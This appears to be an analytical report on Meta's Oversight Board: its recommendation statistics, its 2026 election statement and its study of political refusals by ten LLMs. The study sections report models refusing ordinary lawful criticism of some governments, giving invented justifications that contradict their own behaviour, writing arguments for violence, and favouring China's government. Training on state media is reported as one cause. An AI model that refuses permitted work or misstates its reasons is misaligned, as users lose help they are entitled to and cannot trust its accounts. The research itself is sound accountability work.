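The Board decided only 12 to 16 cases a year in its early period, according to Helfer and Land. By May 2026 it had issued more than 200 binding rulings, according to Engadget. The figures for recommendations are harder to interpret because they come from counts that measure different things.

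| Who counted | As of | Recommendations | Share | What the share includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board, home page | September 2026 | 250+ | 60% | Implemented or in progress |
| Oversight Board, five-year report | December 2025 | 300+ | 75% | Implemented |
| Meta | End of 2025 | 326 | 80% | Meta has promised to implement them or explore whether it can |

The 75% figure comes from a blog post, *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025), which summarised the Board's report. That figure is hard to reconcile with the home page, which gives a lower share even though it includes unfinished work. The home page's total may be out of date, or the two counts may define implementation differently.

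The 80% figure in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) is the least informative because it includes promises to explore a change, which commit Meta to very little. The request to remove "transgenderism" would count towards it, although Meta had neither accepted nor rejected the request a year after first responding.

The Board's own method is more demanding. A committee of members examines public information and internal Meta data, then sorts each recommendation into one of seven categories. One category is for changes that Meta says it has made, or was already making, without publishing information to demonstrate it, according to the Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*. Another covers recommendations that Meta has omitted, declined or "reframed". This keeps the Board from relying entirely on Meta's word, but the categories still measure Meta's compliance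 rather than the effect on users.

The Board has published some evidence that its decisions have effects. After it ruled on an Iranian protest slogan that literally means "death to Khamenei" (Iran's supreme leader at the time), Instagram posts containing the phrase rose by 29%, according to the same blog post. This is closer to what Douek wants than a count of accepted recommendations, although events in Iran could also have increased the slogan's use.

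### Elections in 2026

In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, Meta removed an Instagram account belonging to "No Kings", a protest movement against Trump. Combs (2026) reported in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, for The National, that the company blamed technological glitches while critics complained of suppression. In Brazil, Meta's fraud controls had restricted the advertising accounts of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election, which led to allegations of interference.

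The Board's co-chairs criticised both errors in a statement on 20 October. The Oversight Board (2026) said Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the first. The co-chairs also asked why No Kings was not in cross-check, a programme in which a person reviews any decision against accounts Meta has designated as important before it takes effect. They thought a team of expert reviewers should have handled the restrictions on Lula's accounts. They reminded Meta that in January 2025 it had promised more speech and fewer mistakes.

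After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta to develop and publish measures of how well its election work succeeds. The co-chairs also complained that, four years after that election, Meta still cited totals such as the number of accounts removed, which do not show whether it removed the right ones. Douek criticises the Board's own statistics on similar grounds.

The statement did not require Meta to do anything. The Board has begun to review account bans, so it could take up a suitable appeal over the No Kings account, but any ruling would probably come long after the election. It is even less able to act on Lula's advertising accounts, because advertisements are still outside its remit.

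## Suzor's 2026 study of political speech in AI models

In July 2026 the Oversight Board published its first study of large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text that generate text in reply to requests. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) credits the leadership of Suzor and two staff members, Elsa Meany and Jacob Silver, whereas outsiders cannot trace the Board's rulings to individual members. The study was the Board's first research of its own on an issue outside social media moderation, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (2026).

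The study grew out of the Board's cases about government pressure on platforms. Some countries punish people for criticising their rulers, which international human rights norms do not allow. The researchers wanted to know whether LLMs are more reluctant to criticise those rulers than others, even when the request comes from a country where the criticism is legal.

### How the Board tested the models

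The researchers chose five countries that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. They compared these with Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, which have no such laws or rarely enforce them. In each country they picked four targets: a high office, a named person, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government in general. They wrote seven prompts to use with every target:

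- Two asked for criticism, in the form of a flyer for a protest and a satirical limerick.
- Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it, and whether the user should support it.
- Two involved violence, asking for an argument that violence against the target was justified and for a satirical limerick depicting or endorsing it.

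The team sent each prompt five times to each of ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, for a total of 14,000 requests. Of these, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 responses. The researchers sent the requests in English from Australia in March 2026, through Google and Microsoft cloud services with the optional safety filters turned off. They tested the underlying models that companies build products on, so a chatbot that uses one of these models may behave differently.

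The study also counted evasions as refusals, such as a flyer that praised its target or an opinion that didn't say yes or no. Automated classifiers sorted the responses and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample of 390. Errors at that rate are too small to explain the main result.

### More refusals for restrictive countries

On average, the models refused 34% of requests for flyers and limericks about restrictive countries and 14% of those about permissive ones. After allowing for differences between models, countries and targets, the researchers estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive countries, with a confidence interval from 2.75 to 27. The gap is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, partly because the study covered only ten countries.

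The averages conceal large differences between models. The table shows the refusal rates for critical flyers and limericks for eight of the ten.

| Model | Company | Permissive countries | Restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
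| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |

Three of the ten models showed almost no gap, so a different selection could have produced a noticeably different average. The result is better read as a problem with particular models than as a general property of LLMs.

The contrast was clearest with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which produced a protest flyer criticising Donald Trump all five times the researchers requested one but refused all five requests for the same flyer about Xi Jinping. In one refusal, it replied, "I can't create a flyer critiquing Xi Jinping or any other political leader".

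China had the highest refusal rate, 45% according to Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, and The New Humanitarian listed Thailand, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia with it at the top. Taiwan came fifth, ahead of Turkey, which does not fit the idea that models simply mirror restrictive laws. Turkey enforces such laws, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick produced every flyer requested about President Erdoğan. Taiwan protects free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of the five flyers about President Lai. The models may be reacting to how contentious a subject is, as well as to anything they have absorbed about the law. (The report's table on Taiwan seems to swap the labels of some Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models, since its figures contradict the text. The Claude figures are consistent.)

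### What the models said about their refusals

Some refusals included reasons. Gemini 3 Pro replied that it could not criticise the King of Thailand or violate lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult a monarch. Other replies mentioned the user's safety or a general policy against criticising political leaders.

These reasons are not evidence of what caused the refusals, because an LLM generates an explanation the same way as the rest of its reply, and the explanation can be plausible without describing what produced the refusal. One of Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals to criticise Erdoğan stated a rule covering "any political figure, regardless of country", but the flyers about Trump show that the model followed no such rule. Gemini's reply shows that the model associates the Thai king with lèse-majesté, but not that the law caused the refusal.

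Suzor's earlier research found that people invent explanations when a platform doesn't tell them why it removed a post. An LLM may instead give them a confident but wrong explanation.

### Opinions and violence

The gap did not appear in every type of request. The models refused 41% of requests for opinions about each group of countries. They refused almost all requests involving violence, 94% for permissive countries and 92% for restrictive ones.

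A model that rarely refuses requests may also comply with harmful ones. Gemini 3 Flash wrote every critical flyer and limerick, but it also produced arguments justifying violence against the authorities 46% of the time, more than any other model.

When models did give opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the authorities in permissive countries than in restrictive ones. They were also more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to protest against the authorities in restrictive countries. Both differences were statistically significant, but the evidence for them is weaker than for the refusals, and the models that seldom refused had the most influence on the results. Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 Fast accounted for most of the difference in support, and Llama and the two DeepSeek models for most of the difference on protest.

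The study counted advice against protesting as favourable to the government, which can be misleading because some of that advice looks more like caution on the user's behalf than sympathy for the government. Among answers advising against protesting, 57% of the 232 about restrictive countries mentioned "risk" in the accompanying reasoning, compared with 12% of those about permissive countries. Llama advised against protesting against Xi but also advised against supporting the Chinese Communist Party, citing human rights abuses.

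DeepSeek's answers about China, its home country, are harder to explain as caution. All 60 opinions that DeepSeek-V3.2 gave on China's leaders and institutions were favourable. DeepSeek-R1 was favourable in 84% of its answers about China and 2% of those about Turkey.

### Suzor's "censorship-by-proxy"

In *An Export We Don't Want*, an essay published by the Board, Suzor writes that the "clear implication" of the findings is that the models somehow reflect the speech restrictions of repressive countries. He argues that this could amount to "censorship-by-proxy", whether or not anyone intended it. He says the researchers do not know exactly why it happens, though possible causes include biases in training data and interactions between safety measures. He thinks inadequate due diligence, meaning too little checking for harm to human rights, could explain many of the effects without deliberate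 censorship.

He calls on AI companies to disclose how they train and test their models, and when legal restrictions or government pressure have probably influenced the output. He also wants more due diligence and continuous assessment by independent experts. The report also recommends that when such a restriction affects a reply, users get a notice naming the restriction and the country. The Board made a similar request to Meta in the Öcalan case.

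That remedy will be harder to apply to LLMs. When a moderator removes a post for breaking a rule, the platform can tell the user which rule, but if a model refuses a request because of patterns it learned in training, the company may not know why. The company could disclose deliberate restrictions and government requests now, but it would need further research before it could give honest notices about other refusals.

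Suzor's interpretation also goes somewhat beyond what the study tested. The report gives the example of people in Brisbane who want to protest about events in China or Saudi Arabia but can't get an LLM to help with their flyers. But the flyer prompt began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned, and no prompt mentioned Australia. A model could reasonably treat a request for a flyer about the Saudi government as coming from someone in Saudi Arabia, who might go to prison for handing it out. Refusing might still be wrong, since people under repressive governments also have a right to protest, but it would be a different problem from denying help to someone in Brisbane. The limerick prompt did not mention a protest, and most models refused it less often than the flyer. Rerunning the flyer test with a protest in Brisbane would be a simple way to check Suzor's claim.

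### Possible causes

One possible cause is government-controlled media in the training data. For *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the Chinese-language part of a large public training dataset and found 3.1 million documents that shared long passages with articles the Chinese state had scripted or curated. That is about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. They then gave an older Meta model extra training on state-scripted news. After only 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time.

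Waight and colleagues also found that commercial models answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. They think the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional. Solomon Messing, a co-author, repeated parts of the work on newer models and found the main results still held.

This research makes it plausible that a government can affect foreign AI models without contacting the companies that build them. But it does not explain the Board's main result, because it measured how favourable answers were and did not test refusals. Its strongest effects were also in the language of the state media, whereas the Board wrote its prompts in English. And if propaganda were the main influence, the models would probably have recommended supporting restrictive governments more often, but in the Board's study they did so less often.

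Company choices probably matter too. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro come from the same developer, yet one refused no critical requests and the other refused 30% of those about restrictive countries. The Board suggests that the more consistent behaviour it observed probably comes from the later stages of training, when developers shape how a model responds.

DeepSeek's behaviour may have a more direct cause. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that China's rules require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models political requests that were identical except for the country. Chinese-developed models refused requests about China more often than requests about foreign or fictional places. They also refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests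 for criticism, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. Most of the models the Board tested likewise refused flyers more often than limericks, although the Board's two prompts also differed in other ways.

Liu and colleagues caution that refusal rates alone do not fully measure political control. Their method of changing one feature at a time would help the Board separate the effect of a country's laws from that of concerns about the user's safety or general political sensitivity.

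### Reactions and newer models

Several of the companies did not immediately reply to questions from the Associated Press, Tang (2026) reported in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*. Four weeks later, Meta declined to comment to Fortune, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*. The companies hold most of the evidence about how they trained the models, so their silence leaves the cause unresolved.

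Clay Calvert, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that free-speech advocates should take the findings seriously. He compared the study with a proposed policy statement from the US Federal Trade Commission, which worries that AI companies secretly train models to distort answers for ideological reasons. Nearly all the Commission's examples were hypothetical, while the Board had data. Calvert accepted that the cause was an "unresolved, black-box issue". He also repeated the Brisbane example without noting that the prompts had placed the protest elsewhere.

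Several of the tested models are out of date. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, and its *Model deprecations* page recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead. Google planned to shut down the tested preview of Gemini 3 Pro on 9 March, the month of the Board's test, and told developers to move to version 3.1, according to *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a thread on its developer forum. DeepSeek has released V4 Pro, which Messing found the most favourable to China of nine current models, in both English and Chinese. Meta has a newer system, Muse Spark.

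The Board acknowledges that its results may not apply to other versions. Newer models could be better or worse, and only repeated testing would show which. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues describe AI Watchman, a system they built to track refusals over time, which is a practical example of the continuous assessment Suzor wants.

### The Board's authority over AI companies

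The Board cannot make any of the six companies act on the study. Its binding decisions apply to content on Meta's platforms, not to Meta's AI models. The report contains suggestions for the industry, but no company has to respond to them. Engadget noted that no company besides Meta had publicly shown interest in working with the Board.

Meta funds the Board, which creates a conflict of interest when the Board tests Meta's competitors. The report states that Meta had "no role in this research" and that the Board commissioned an independent review from Duco Advisors, a consultancy. The results do not appear to favour Meta, whose Llama 4 Maverick had one of the wider gaps, while models from Google and xAI had none. The report also sets out its prompts and refusal criteria, so other researchers can repeat the test.

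The Board has another interest in the outcome, because it has been hoping to work for AI companies. A study that finds a need for independent oversight helps make the case for hiring the Board. This is a reason to be careful with the Board's more dramatic descriptions of the findings, though it does not make the findings wrong. Carozza told Engadget that the study showed "extended censorship by proxy that goes across borders", a firmer claim than Suzor's statement that what it found could amount to censorship.

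The Board has more access when the AI system belongs to Meta. In March 2026, Meta announced plans to use more advanced AI models in content moderation. The Board's four co-chairs, who do not include Suzor, responded in a statement titled *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They thought the change could reduce wrongful removals and spare human reviewers from disturbing material, but warned that AI models struggle with sarcasm and coded language. They called for independent oversight and for Meta to publish its test results.

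On 1 October the Oversight Board announced a new project on the subject in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board promises guidance for all companies that use LLMs to moderate posts, and invites public comments on matters such as appeals, audits and languages with little training data. The announcement does not name the members involved, so it is not known whether Suzor is one of them. The Board will draw on confidential early access to Meta's new moderation system, so outsiders may be unable to check some of the evidence behind its advice.
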